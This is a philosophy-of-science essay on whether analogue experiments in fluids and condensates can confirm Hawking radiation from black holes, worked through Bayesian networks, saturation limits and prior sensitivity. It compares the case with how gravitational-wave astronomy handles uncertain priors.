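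This last inference is too quick. Laboratory copper may be a fair guide to laboratory iron, and laboratory iron to the iron in Earth's core, but laboratory copper could still be a poor guide to the core because the differences between the metals might matter only at very high pressure. The Sun is also an easier case than a black hole, since neutrinos travel straight from its core to detectors on Earth, while no comparable signal has reached us from just outside a horizon. Evans and Thébault themselves consider the theory of the Sun's nuclear reactions established only with the neutrino evidence.

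Nappo and Cangiotti argue that the objection would rule out too much. In 1610 Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains and valleys from wavy lines on its surface that resembled the shadows of mountains on Earth. The inference required light to travel in straight lines on the Moon, as it does on Earth, and nobody had good evidence for that at the time. If relying on an unconfirmed assumption about the target always prevented confirmation, Galileo's observations would have been no evidence for lunar mountains, which is hard to believe.

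The example shows that the general rule is wrong, but it makes analogue experiments look better than it should. Galileo observed the Moon itself. As the Sun rose over the lunar landscape, the lit peaks grew and the shadows shrank, as they should if light travels in straight lines, so his observations could test that assumption as well as his conclusion. Observations of phonons in a condensate, by contrast, cannot test whether the framework fits a black hole.

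These replies do not answer a weaker version of the objection. Evans and Thébault insist that it is as unreasonable to be certain that the universality arguments fail as to be certain that they succeed. This defends middling credences, which are not enough for confirmation. We have middling credences about two separate coin tosses, yet neither toss is evidence about the other. Confirmation also requires a correlation between what happens in the laboratory and what happens at a black hole, and experiments on fluids alone cannot provide evidence of it.

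Nappo and Cangiotti accept this for universality arguments and rely instead on physical similarities between the two systems. Evans and Thébault also concede part of it, namely that someone with a low credence in the universality arguments will never find Hawking's prediction well supported, however many analogue experiments succeed.

### Splitting the linking assumption

Dardashti and colleagues use a single X for the laboratory and the black hole. To see how much depends on this, we can split it. Let L be the claim that ultra-high-frequency physics does not significantly affect the Hawking spectrum in laboratory systems, and let B be the same claim about black holes. The network becomes

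**M ← B ← L → A → E**

and the gain has one more factor than before:

Δ = (m1 − m0) × [P(B given L) − P(B given not-L)] × [P(L given E) − P(L)],

where m1 and m0 are now P(M given B) and P(M given not-B). The arrow from L to B does not mean that fluids influence black holes. It only records how much learning about one should change our credence about the other.

Suppose the credence in L is still 0.6, but the credence in B is 0.68 if L is true and 0.48 if L is false. The starting credence in B is then 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.60, and the starting credence in M is 0.66, as in the worked example. The experiment still raises the credence in L from 0.60 to 0.711, but it raises the credence in B only to 0.622 and the credence in M only to 0.673. The gain in M has fallen from 0.067 to 0.013, although nothing about the laboratory has changed. The drop after a failed experiment shrinks in the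 same proportion, from 0.150 to 0.030.

The figures 0.48 and 0.68 are right for someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a single reason settles both L and B, and an 80% chance that the two are independent, with a probability of 0.6 each. The table shows the gain for other probabilities of a shared reason.

| Chance of a shared reason | P(B given L) | P(B given not-L) | Gain in credence in M |
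|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The original network with a single X corresponds to the top row. A defender could say that the original m1 and m0 already allowed for doubt about the connection, so a further discount counts that doubt twice. To check this, suppose physicists established that short waves ruin the thermal spectrum in every laboratory system. Someone whose link strength is 0.6 should then cut their credence in the black hole model from 0.66 to 0.30. With a 20% chance of a shared reason, their credence would fall only to 0.59. Anyone who would respond that black holes are different anyway has a small link strength, and should also expect only a small gain from a favorable result.

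### Can evidence support the link?

In *Putting theory in its place*, published in print in 2025, Field considers what would justify a strong link. According to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, Field holds that universality arguments cannot carry a result from an analogue to a black hole unless physicists know that the microscopic physics of the two systems is similar in the relevant respects, or can observe the systems' large-scale behaviour.

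Successful cases elsewhere meet these conditions. Physicists have observed both a pendulum and an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor, and know that the same equation fits them, so a test of resonance in one is a good guide to the other. The critical exponents that Wilson's method predicts agree well with measurements on real materials. For Hawking radiation from black holes, physicists have neither the observations nor the microscopic theory.

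Linnemann and Wüthrich read Field as taking the middle position that analogue experiments could not significantly confirm Hawking's prediction, but could confirm it a little if the universality argument had enough empirical support. In June 2026 they argued that even this is too generous, because any support for the link faces a dilemma.

If m1 and m0 rest on speculative theory, scientists have too little confidence in them for the result from the fluid to count as confirmation about black holes. Linnemann and Wüthrich base this on how physicists treat uncertain priors in research on gravitational waves. A positive Δ is then only a reason to do more research on ultra-high-frequency physics. If m1 and m0 rest instead on an established theory of quantum gravity, T, which implies that black holes radiate as Hawking predicted, P(M given T) is already close to 1. The gain from the experiment,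 P(M given E and T) − P(M given T), is then close to zero, and the experiment is no longer needed.

They think Field's conditions lead to the same conclusion. If physicists could observe a black hole's radiation, they would not need the analogue, and if they knew enough about the black hole's microscopic physics, they would already have T. Linnemann and Wüthrich ask how anyone could find a universality argument whose assumptions do not amount to knowing the full theory.

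Wilson's method is a partial answer because, for critical points, it requires knowing only the number of dimensions and the symmetries, which is far less than a full theory of the material. If physicists learned something comparable about quantum gravity, and it raised the chance of a shared reason from 0.2 to 0.6 while leaving the credence in B at 0.6, the gain would triple from 0.013 to 0.040. The gain would shrink if further discoveries came close to settling B. At a credence of 0.95 in B, even a proof of B could raise the credence in M by only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. But over a wide range between ignorance and certainty, the link has some support and E still raises the credence in M.

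An established theory could also leave M open because nobody can do the calculation. Engineers know the equations for airflow but still test model aircraft in wind tunnels. Linnemann and Wüthrich's argument covers only a T that physicists know to imply Hawking radiation. If T were too hard to solve near a horizon, but physicists could show that some fluid obeys the same equations there, an experiment on that fluid could tell them something they had not been able to calculate from T.

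The dilemma therefore does not prove that well-supported analogue confirmation is impossible, but it is harder to reject as a description of the present situation, because physicists have little partial knowledge of the right kind. Nappo and Cangiotti cite calculations in which Hawking radiation survives when something other than dispersion controls the behaviour of short waves. They also quote Unruh's remark that, although something could make gravity behave differently from every analogue, "it is hard to imagine what that something could be". But these are theoretical considerations, and they acknowledge that simulations and experiments give more ambiguous results when dispersion is very weak.

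Experimental tests of Lorentz invariance provide evidence about physics at short distances, and so far they count against the special frame in Unruh and Schützhold's argument. Gryb and colleagues suggest combining that argument with the one from horizon symmetries, which would cover a wider range of short-distance physics. This is difficult because the symmetry argument treats the black hole as unchanging, while a derivation like Hawking's depends on the hole having formed by collapse. Without progress of this kind, a physicist can defend a probability above zero for a shared reason, but has little basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.2.

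## Combining results from several kinds of system

One success in one fluid gives only a small gain, even to someone who accepts a strong link. But physicists look for the Hawking effect in many media, including water, condensates, light in optical fibres and superfluid helium-3, and success in several of them ought to count for more than success in one. To calculate how much more, Dardashti and colleagues give each kind of system its own branch of the network:

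- M ← X → A₁ → E₁
- X → A₂ → E₂
- and so on, up to X → Aₙ → Eₙ

A₁ is the claim that the model of the first system is adequate, and E₁ is the observation of the predicted effect in that system. Their Theorem 2 states that the total gain Δₙ is positive and grows with every further success, provided that 0 < x < 1, m1 > m0, and every system has a1 > a0 and e1 > e0.

### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

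No arrow joins one branch to another, so once we fix whether X is true, the results are independent and we can multiply their probabilities. The chance of n successes is α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ if X is true and β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ if X is false. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is therefore the product of the separate ratios:

γ = (α₁/β₁) × (α₂/β₂) × … × (αₙ/βₙ)

Each ratio is above 1, because α − β equals (a1 − a0)(e1 − e0) for that system. So γ grows with every success. Multiplying the old odds on X by γ and turning the result back into a probability gives

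P(X given all n successes) = xγ / (xγ + 1 − x).

The successes bear on M only through X, so the gain is still the link strength times the rise in the credence in X:

Δₙ = x(1 − x)(m1 − m0)(γ − 1) / (xγ + 1 − x)

This increases with γ, which proves the theorem. For n = 1 it is the same as the formula for a single experiment.

The systems don't have to be equally informative. If a condensate has the worked example's ratio of 1.64 and a second, poorly controlled system has a ratio of 1.10, success in both gives γ = 1.80 and a gain of 0.078, compared with 0.067 for the condensate alone.

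Theorem 2 covers only the case where every experiment succeeds, but the same method works when some fail. In the worked example, a failure multiplies the odds on X by 0.18/0.50 = 0.36, which cancels about two successes. Three successes and one failure give a gain of 0.063, slightly less than the gain from a single success. Anyone who combines published successes therefore needs to know how many other teams looked for the effect and did not find it.

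### Why the gain levels off

Suppose that every system has the ratio of 1.64 and that every experiment succeeds.

| Successful systems | Credence in X | Credence in M | Gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 0.727 | 0.067 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.121 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.821 | 0.161 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.208 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.897 | 0.237 | 99% |
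| Limit | 1 | 0.900 | 0.240 | 100% |

The experiments can at most make us certain of X, and someone who is certain of X has a credence of m1 in M. The largest possible gain is therefore

m1 − P(M) = m1 − [x·m1 + (1 − x)·m0] = (1 − x)(m1 − m0).

Dardashti and colleagues call this the saturation point, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the worked example. The remaining 0.1 of doubt about M concerns things other than ultra-high-frequency physics, such as whether the radiation disturbs the spacetime it travels on, and successful experiments in fluids do not reduce this doubt.

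Nappo and Cangiotti quote the complaint in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that, on the Bayesian account, physicists could gain ever more confirmation by running more laboratory experiments. Theorem 2 does imply this, but the increases become tiny and their sum cannot pass the limit.

The final credence in M can be high even when the limit on the gain is low. With x = 0.9, m1 = 0.99 and m0 = 0.19, the gain cannot exceed 0.08, but the credence in M can reach 0.99. Conversely, with x = 0.1, m1 = 0.50 and m0 = 0.01, the gain can reach 0.44, although the credence in M cannot exceed 0.50.

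### Are three or four successes enough?

Dardashti and colleagues plot the gain for three values of x, with a link strength of 0.8 and a ratio of 1.9 for every system. They say that if x is greater than 0.5, "saturation can be reached after only three or four successful analogue experiments".

"Saturation" is too strong a description of this curve, though "most of the gain" would be fair. At x = 0.5 the limit is 0.40. Three successes give γ = 6.86 and a gain of 0.298, or 75% of the limit, and four give 0.343, or 86%. It takes six successes to pass 95% and nine to pass 99%. As x approaches 1, the share of the limit rises only to 1 − 1/γ, which is 85% after three successes and 92% after four. So for any x, at least 15% of the possible gain remains after three successes.

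How quickly the credence rises also depends on the ratio. To get a ratio of 1.9 with the worked example's other laboratory inputs, a0 has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.41, so physicists would have to be a little more doubtful that the fluid model could work without X. With the original ratio of 1.64 and x at 0.6, it takes eight successes for the credence to pass 95%.

In the worked example, each experiment has an 18% chance of failing even if X is true, so the chance of ten successes out of ten is only 14%. A more typical record of eight successes and two failures gives a gain of 0.186, about the same as four successes and no failures.

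### Could the evidence become conclusive?

In 2017 Dardashti and colleagues argued that Hawking radiation from black holes "could be confirmed" if experimenters detected its counterpart in diverse versions of the analogue. Thébault, one of the co-authors, had made a stronger claim in an October 2016 preprint. It said that with demonstrations in many different media, the degree of confirmation "can be amplified very quickly", and that analogue experiments could plausibly provide support that is "conclusive, rather than merely incremental".

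Thébault cited the Bayesian analysis for this, but it supports only the claim about speed. Dardashti and colleagues had already derived the saturation limit in the December 2015 version. In the 2019 paper they concluded that, with plausible priors, even an extraordinarily large range of experiments would not be conclusive. Nappo and Cangiotti note that the printed version of Thébault's essay, also from 2019, has "substantial" in place of "conclusive".

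The claim about speed is right for someone who starts with a middling credence in X. In the worked example, a second success nearly doubles the gain. But the claim is wrong for a strong sceptic. The plot in the 2015 version includes curves for x = 0.1 and x = 0.01. With a ratio of 1.9, someone who starts at 0.01 needs eight successes before their credence in X exceeds 0.5, and until about that point each success raises their credence by more than the previous one. Conclusiveness depends on m1, because credence in M cannot reach 0.99 unless m1 is at least 0.99.

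### Ratios that shrink towards 1

The limit calculation assumes that γ grows without bound. The theorem's conditions do not guarantee this, because they require only that every ratio is above 1, but Dardashti and colleagues treat it as a fact.

Suppose the first system has a ratio of 1.64, the second 1.32, the third 1.16, and so on, with the excess over 1 halving each time. Every condition of Theorem 2 holds and every success raises the credence in M, but γ never passes 2.94. The total gain from infinitely many successes is 0.129, little more than half of the supposed limit and barely above the 0.121 from two systems at full strength. In general, γ grows without bound only if the sum of the excesses over 1 is infinite. This happens if all the ratios stay above some fixed value such as 1.1, but the theorem's conditions don't ensure that they do.

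There are practical reasons to expect some shrinking. Teams tend to start with the systems they can control best, so experiments on later systems may have a higher rate of false positives. Theorists may also learn from the first few media how to calculate the emission in the next, which would raise a0 for the later systems.

The ratio for each medium in which teams have already reported something therefore has to be judged separately. The Vancouver flow had no horizon, so a ratio of 1 is reasonable for water. If condensates keep their ratio of 1.64 and the two newer systems, optical fibres and superconducting qubits, get 1.23 each (the value for a false-positive rate of 0.5), the gain is 0.113. These ratios are only illustrative. Counting all four media as full successes would give a gain of 0.189, but anyone using that figure has to defend a ratio of 1.64 for each.

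### Shared sources of error

The product rule also requires the results to be independent once we know whether X is true. The results don't meet this requirement if the experiments can all go wrong for the same reason.

Suppose several teams work on different media but use the same method of analysis, and there is a 0.2 chance that the method is flawed in a way that makes the predicted signal appear in any data. If the method is sound, let the chance of success be 0.775 when X is true and 0.375 when X is false. The overall chances for one experiment are then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.775 = 0.82 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.50, exactly as in the worked example. A single success is worth as much as before. For two successes, however, the probabilities are

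- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.775² = 0.681 if X is true
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375² = 0.313 if X is false

and their ratio is 2.18 instead of 1.64² = 2.69. The two experiments count as about 1.6 independent ones.

| Successes | Ratio if independent | Gain | Ratio with the shared method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.067 | 1.64 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 0.121 | 2.18 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 4.41 | 0.161 | 2.36 | 0.108 |
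| 5 | 11.9 | 0.208 | 2.06 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 141 | 0.237 | 1.31 | 0.038 |

The gain starts to fall after three successes, so Theorem 2 does not hold here. A sound method would produce some failures, and a long run without any suggests that the method cannot produce a negative result. After ten successes, the credence that the method is flawed has risen from 0.2 to 0.84. One failure among the ten experiments would have ruled out the flaw and given a gain of 0.238.

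The flaw in this example is extreme. The gain eventually falls only if a flawed method gives the predicted result more reliably than a sound one when X is true. With a milder flaw, the gain keeps rising, but more slowly than the product rule implies. The most direct remedy is to run the analysis on data from a flow without a horizon. If it finds nothing, the teams can rule out a flaw of this kind and use the product rule again.

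### Repeating an experiment and changing the medium

Steinhauer ran the 2015 condensate experiment 4,600 times, but the reported correlations come from all the runs combined. The runs therefore make up one observation, E, with one ratio, rather than 4,600 observations whose ratios can be multiplied together. Thébault counts the repetition as internal validation because it helps show that Steinhauer learned something true about that particular condensate. Extending the result to all condensates with sonic horizons is a further step, and extending it to black holes is another, for which Thébault relies on the universality argument.

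Repeating the whole experiment, with new runs and a new analysis, produces a second observation, but both observations bear on the same fluid model. The network is therefore X → A with two arrows leading from A, one to each result. The probability of two successes is 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.73 if X is true and 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41 if X is false, which gives a ratio of 1.78. The gain rises from 0.067 to 0.077, whereas a success in a second medium would have raised it to 0.121.

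Repeating the experiment endlessly could at most make us certain that the fluid model is adequate. The ratio a1/a0 would then be 1.8 and the gain 0.078, so almost all the benefit of repetition comes from the first repeat. The benefit calculated for that repeat assumes that the errors in the two experiments are independent. If a fault in the apparatus affected both, the second would add even less.

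The 2015 version counts a system as new only if it has a different model, whose equations match those of the others in form but describe different physics. Replacing rubidium with another kind of atom would not count, because the laws would stay the same. In practice, there are intermediate cases. Two condensates with different atoms share a microscopic theory, and if that theory were wrong about short waves, both models could fail together, so their combined ratio would lie between 1.78 and 2.69.

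### Does variety count for anything in itself?

Nappo and Cangiotti deny that a variety of media has evidential value "per se". They think Dardashti and colleagues are relying on enumerative induction, which infers that something will happen in the next case because it happened in several earlier ones. Such inferences are weak when we already know that the next case is different, and Nappo and Cangiotti identify an important difference here. The successful experiments show that the radiation survives when the equations for fluids break down at small scales, whereas the prediction is that it survives when the semi-classical equations for gravity break down. Biologists also generalise from a few species to many, but common ancestry justifies their inference.

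Defenders of the network can answer that X plays the role of common ancestry. If there is no common reason for the effect to survive, each medium's result depends on its own microscopic details, and the worked example gives each success an even chance. The probability of five successes in five media is then 3%, compared with 37% if X is true. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how improbable the successes would be without a common reason, not just on how many there are.

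This reply works only if X is credible to begin with, and Nappo and Cangiotti, who think that x should be low, expect much smaller gains. They are right about the first few experiments. One success raises a sceptic's credence in M by 0.032 if x starts at 0.1, compared with 0.067 for someone who starts at 0.6. But the limit of the total gain is 0.54 for the sceptic and only 0.24 for the other person, and after four successes the sceptic's total gain is already larger, at 0.207 compared with 0.189. The sceptic's credence in M is still lower at that point, at 0.57 compared with 0.85. So a low x makes variety more important, because a sceptic needs many successes to be convinced.

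In Nappo and Cangiotti's own Bayesian model, variety among the systems can also add confirmation. The model has a common assumption R, much like X, that the radiation is robust to physical details across a range of systems that includes black holes. They say that a further success F adds confirmation to an earlier success E if and only if P(E and F given R) is greater than P(E given R). As printed, no result can meet this condition, because two successes together are never more probable than one of them alone. F must instead be more probable, given E, if R is true than if R is false, which means that the next likelihood ratio must be above 1. The disagreement is then about how quickly the ratios shrink. Nappo and Cangiotti expect the confirmation from further media to diminish quickly, unless a new system adds a similarity or difference that matters to the trans-Planckian problem, such as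 spontaneous instead of stimulated emission.

They also give variety a "derivative" role in ruling out other explanations of a thermal signal, which could matter a good deal. Turbulence might imitate the effect in water, and stray light might do so in an optical fibre, but the two are unlikely to both produce the predicted spectrum by accident. Changing the medium therefore helps make the errors independent, as long as the method of analysis changes too.

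The known differences between fluids and gravity most affect the link between laboratory systems and black holes. If we split X into L for laboratory systems and B for black holes, with a 20% chance of a shared reason, the saturation limit for M falls from 0.24 to 0.048, because even certainty about L leaves B in doubt. Successful experiments in any number of media then raise credence in M by less than the first success does in the original network.

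## Testing how strongly the answer depends on the inputs

Two physicists can agree about everything that happened in the laboratory and still calculate different credence gains. If they differ only on whether fluids and black holes share a reason for X, one who assumes they do might calculate a gain of 0.067, while one who gives it a 20% chance would calculate 0.013. Anyone quoting a gain should therefore find out how much it would change with other defensible inputs. The simplest test is to change one input, hold the other six fixed and recalculate.

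### One input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input of the worked example in the direction that reduces the gain. The last column gives the saturation limit, the largest gain that any number of successes could produce.

| Input | Worked example | Changed to | Gain from one success | Limit after many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.067 | 0.24 |
| x | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
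| m1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| m0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.24 |
| a0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| e1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| e0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.24 |

The ratio of α to β depends only weakly on e1, the chance of detecting a real effect. Lowering e1 by 0.4 reduces the ratio only from 1.64 to 1.53, because an insensitive apparatus often misses the effect whether or not X is true, so α and β fall in nearly the same proportion. Raising the false-positive rate e0 by 0.4 reduces the ratio to 1.23. A team with limited time will therefore usually gain more by ruling out false positives than by improving sensitivity.

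If physicists were instead much more doubtful that the fluid model could work without X, and set a0 at 0.2, the gain would double to 0.135, far more than a perfect measurement could achieve.

The results in a table like this depend on how far each input moves. Each input should move across the range of values that informed people hold, rather than by the same amount as the others, because people who know the apparatus may agree on e1 to within 0.1 while people who work on gravity disagree about m0 by 0.5.

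Changing one input at a time also doesn't show the combined effect of errors in several inputs. Setting either x to 0.95 or m0 to 0.8 cuts the gain to about a sixth of its original value. Doing both cuts it to 0.002, about a thirty-fifth.

Physicists with very different opinions about black holes can also get the same small gain. For a physicist who sets m0 at 0.8, the credence in M rises from 0.86 to 0.87. For one who sets m1 at 0.2 and m0 at 0.1, it rises from 0.16 to 0.17. The gain is 0.011 in both cases, although the first physicist thinks Hawking's prediction is probably true and the second thinks it is probably false.

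### What more experiments can settle

The credence gain from a single experiment depends on all seven inputs. After many successes, the four laboratory inputs stop mattering and the gain approaches (1 − x)(m1 − m0), provided that the likelihood ratios do not shrink towards 1. If x is between 0.3 and 0.9 and the link strength, m1 − m0, is between 0 and 0.8, this limit can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

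Linnemann and Wüthrich begin from a familiar strength of Bayesian reasoning, that people with different priors reach much the same credences given enough data. This is true of X in the network. After ten successes with a ratio of 1.64 each, a physicist who started with x at 0.1 has a credence in X of 0.94, and one who started at 0.9 has one above 0.99.

Successful experiments need not bring people's credences in M closer together. The physicist of the worked example starts with a credence in M of 0.66, and the doubter starts at 0.16. Enough successes would make both certain of X, and their credences in M would then be 0.9 and 0.2. The gap between them would grow from 0.50 to 0.70, even though both accepted the same evidence and made no mistakes. The experiments never test m1, so they cannot remove this disagreement.

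### Where the gain is largest

The gain from one success is

Δ = (m1 − m0) × x(1 − x)(α − β) / [xα + (1 − x)β].

Δ is largest at a value of x below 1/2. Linnemann and Wüthrich note that Δ is proportional to x and to 1 − x, and infer that it is largest for someone indifferent between X and not-X. The product x(1 − x) does peak at 1/2, but x also appears in the denominator, P(E). A higher x makes success more likely, and a success you expected changes your credence less.

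To find it, hold the other inputs fixed and differentiate with respect to x. The slope has the same sign as

(1 − x)²β − x²α,

an expression that also occurs, with its sign reversed, in the appendix of Dardashti and colleagues. It is zero when x√α = (1 − x)√β, so the gain peaks at

x = √β / (√α + √β).

This is below 1/2 because α is greater than β. At this value of x, P(E) equals √(αβ), and the gain simplifies to

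largest Δ = (m1 − m0)(√α − √β) / (√α + √β).

The correction matters a good deal for strong evidence but hardly at all for one weak experiment. In the worked example, the gain peaks at 0.074 when x = 0.44, compared with 0.073 at x = 1/2. For several successes, the same formulas hold with the combined likelihood ratio γ in place of α/β. After ten successes, γ is 141 and the gain peaks at 0.51 when x = 0.08, compared with 0.30 at x = 1/2.

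The expected size of the change, averaged over success and failure, peaks at a prior credence of 1/2. An indifferent physicist can therefore expect to learn the most from running the experiment, although a success raises a moderate sceptic's credence the most.

Linnemann and Wüthrich use their observation to argue that Δ is highly sensitive to x, which is only partly right for one experiment because Δ changes little near its peak. In the worked example, any x from 0.25 to 0.65 gives a gain between 0.062 and 0.074. The choice of x matters much more if x is close to 0 or 1, or if there have been many successes. By contrast, halving the link strength always halves the gain.

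The formula for the largest gain is also useful for checking other people's claims. The link strength cannot exceed 1, so nobody who accepts a likelihood ratio of 1.64 can raise their credence in M by more than 0.123 after one success, whatever they think about black holes. Turned round, the formula gives the weakest evidence that could produce a claimed gain:

α/β ≥ [(m1 − m0 + Δ) / (m1 − m0 − Δ)]².

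With a link strength of 0.6, a gain of 0.5 requires a ratio of at least 11² = 121. In the worked example, that would take ten successes in ten different media and no failures, with a starting credence in X near 0.08.

Whatever the network, no gain can exceed 1 − P(M), which is 0.34 in the worked example.

### How gravitational-wave astronomers treat uncertain priors

Results that depend on priors are common in science, and in their June 2026 paper Linnemann and Wüthrich ask what scientists do about them. Their example is gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that the LIGO and Virgo detectors have recorded from merging black holes. Astronomers use Bayes' theorem to estimate the black holes' masses and spins from each signal. Some of these quantities barely affect the signal, so estimates of them depend heavily on the prior.

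In the first years, astronomers mostly used ignorance priors, which spread credence evenly over the possible values, and they tested what difference this made. In *Impact of Bayesian priors on the characterization of binary black hole coalescences*, Vitale, Gerosa and colleagues (2017) reanalysed two detections and a weaker candidate signal using eight different priors. They looked mainly at the effective spin, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if the black holes, on balance, spin in the same direction as they orbit each other.

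The effect of the prior depended on the strength of the signal. For GW151226, recorded on 26 December 2015, all eight priors gave a credence of at least 99% that the effective spin was positive, although the estimates of its size differed. For the weak candidate, the data fitted an effective spin near either 0 or 0.5, and which value was favoured depended on the prior.

Vitale and colleagues also noticed that the standard prior favours one of the two explanations that astronomers want to test. It treats all spin directions as equally likely, which is what astronomers expect if the black holes met in a dense star cluster. If the black holes formed together as a pair of stars, astronomers expect their spins to be aligned. Critics see a similar problem in the link between fluids and black holes.

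Once there were ten mergers to compare, astronomers could estimate how masses and spins vary across the population and use that estimate as the prior for each merger. For GW170729, a merger with an unusually high mass and spin, the credence that the effective spin was positive was 99% under the standard prior. Miller, Callister and Farr (2020), in *The Low Effective Spin of Binary Black Holes*, found that a population prior lowered this credence to 92% and the most probable effective spin from about 0.4 to 0.1. For GW151226, the credence that the effective spin was positive stayed at 99%.

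The estimated mass of the heavier black hole in GW170729 changed even more. Switching from the standard prior to the population prior lowered it from 51.2 to 38.9 solar masses (Fishbach, Farr and Holz 2019, *The Most Massive Binary Black Hole Detections*). This moved the black hole from probably above the suspected upper limit for such black holes, 45 solar masses, to probably below it. (Linnemann and Wüthrich give the change as 45 to 38, but 45 is the limit, not the earlier estimate.)

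Population priors also rest on assumptions. The mass estimate of Fishbach and colleagues is only as reliable as their model of how masses are distributed. *Impact of Spin Priors on the Population Inference* (2026) shows in simulated populations that the inferred distribution of spins can depend on the prior astronomers chose for the individual mergers. Linnemann and Wüthrich accept that the assumptions have moved to the population level rather than disappeared, but they think the priors for single events have become more empirical.

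### A rule for trusting a positive gain

Linnemann and Wüthrich use this history to support a rule that a positive Δ counts as confirmation only if scientists trust the priors enough. The more the result would change under other priors, the more scientists must trust the ones used. They apply the rule to small gains as well as large ones. Since Δ depends directly on m1 − m0, which rests on disputed theory, they conclude that experiments on fluids do not confirm Hawking's prediction even slightly.

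To some extent the rule redefines "confirmation". Linnemann and Wüthrich reserve the word for support that a scientific community can rely on, but the Bayesian use is not a mistake. Theorem 1 is about confirmation in the Bayesian sense, and nothing in gravitational-wave astronomy could refute it.

Part of the rule also still applies after the change of vocabulary. If nobody has grounds for choosing a link strength of 0.6 over 0.12, a gain of 0.067 mostly reflects the choice of 0.6, and calculating it to three decimal places does not make it more reliable.

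The rule is hard to apply, though, because Linnemann and Wüthrich do not specify how much trust a given sensitivity requires. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree on whether there is confirmation. One could make the rule more definite by requiring Δ to be positive for every set of inputs that informed people defend. This version needs no measure of trust, but it lets a single respected critic who sets the link strength to zero block the claim of confirmation.

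A physicist who is unsure of the link strength can use its average instead of a range, because the gain is proportional to the link strength. Equal credence in link strengths of 0 and 0.6 gives an average of 0.3 and a gain of 0.033, as long as their uncertainty about the link is independent of whether X is true. They need the range when they tell others what the experiment showed, since others may weigh the possibilities differently.

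### A stable sign with an unstable size

Changing the prior may change the size of a gain without changing its direction. For GW170729, the standard prior is symmetric about zero, so the credence in a positive effective spin was 0.5 before the signal and 0.99 afterwards. The population prior is centred close to zero, so the credence again started near 0.5, but it rose only to 0.92. The signal made a positive spin more probable under both priors, but treating the sign of the spin as settled would have been overconfident.

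Astronomers make claims of this weaker kind, even about the same merger. In *What GW170729's exceptional mass and spin tells us about its family tree*, Kimball, Berry and Kalogera (2019) asked whether one of the merging black holes had formed in an earlier merger. The mass and spin favoured this hypothesis by a Bayes factor of 6 to 7, which they call moderate evidence. But they expected only a small fraction of mergers to involve such a black hole, and concluded that there was no strong evidence for the hypothesis overall. If the fraction were 2%, for example, a Bayes factor of 6.5 would raise the credence only to 12%.

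Kimball and colleagues also warn that their results are sensitive to the assumed distribution of masses, but they still report the moderate evidence. So scientists in Linnemann and Wüthrich's own example sometimes describe a prior-sensitive result as evidence while declining to accept the hypothesis. This counts against extending the rule to every small gain.

For the fluid and the black hole, the sign is stable only if nobody can reasonably set m1 equal to or below m0. To get a link strength of exactly zero, a critic has to be certain that the two systems share no reason for X, or think that a possible negative connection exactly cancels the positive one. Both positions are hard to defend. A critic could argue that a negative connection outweighs the positive one, but the objections to the model have mostly been that the connection is missing, not that it is negative.

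The claim that phonons raise the credence in Hawking's prediction by some unknown amount is therefore fairly safe, but also very weak.

### Does the comparison with astronomy hold?

Linnemann and Wüthrich rely on a single case study and say they assume its lessons generalise. An important difference from analogue experiments is that astronomers could improve their priors by observing more members of the same population. They could also check whether an odd event belonged to it. Fishbach and colleagues describe a test in which analysts refitted the population model without GW170729 and got consistent results. A similar catalogue of fluids, condensates and optical fibres would contain no black hole whose Hawking radiation anyone had measured, so physicists could not check whether black holes belong in it.

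In astronomy, the data can also count against a prior. One of the eight priors that Vitale and colleagues tried assumes that both black holes spin almost in line with their orbit. The data from LIGO's first detection, GW150914, were about fifty times less probable under that prior than under the standard one. No result from a fluid experiment can count against a particular m1 or m0 in this way.

These differences make sensitivity a worse problem for the analogue result than for the early spin estimates. Vitale and colleagues expected louder signals to make the choice of prior less important, whereas a solar-mass black hole may never produce a detectable signal. But the same differences make astronomers' habits a poor guide for physicists here. Astronomers can withhold judgement on a sensitive result because better data are on the way. Physicists might have to withhold judgement indefinitely,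 so a provisional estimate with its assumptions stated is more useful to them than it would be in astronomy.

How much trust a link deserves also varies between analogue experiments. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) notes that opinions on the Hawking case still conflict, but argues that the case is stronger for condensates that imitate the expanding universe. According to the review, quantum field theory on a curved background is well tested in cosmology, so only particular situations are out of reach, not the whole system. If that is right, evidence about the target itself supports the link strength, and the rule would allow confirmation. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* is more skeptical of those tests because they depend on inflation.

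### Incremental and significant confirmation

Much of the dispute comes from confusing claims of different strength. Incremental confirmation requires only that Δ is above zero. Significant confirmation requires a gain large enough to matter, and conclusive confirmation requires a final credence close to 1.

Linnemann and Wüthrich read the 2017 paper by Dardashti and colleagues as claiming significant confirmation and the 2019 paper as claiming merely incremental confirmation. For the second reading, they cite a passage in which Dardashti and colleagues deny that even very many experiments would be conclusive. This denial is compatible with significant confirmation. In the worked example, the credence in M can rise by 0.24 and still reach only 0.90, which most people would call a significant gain but an inconclusive result.

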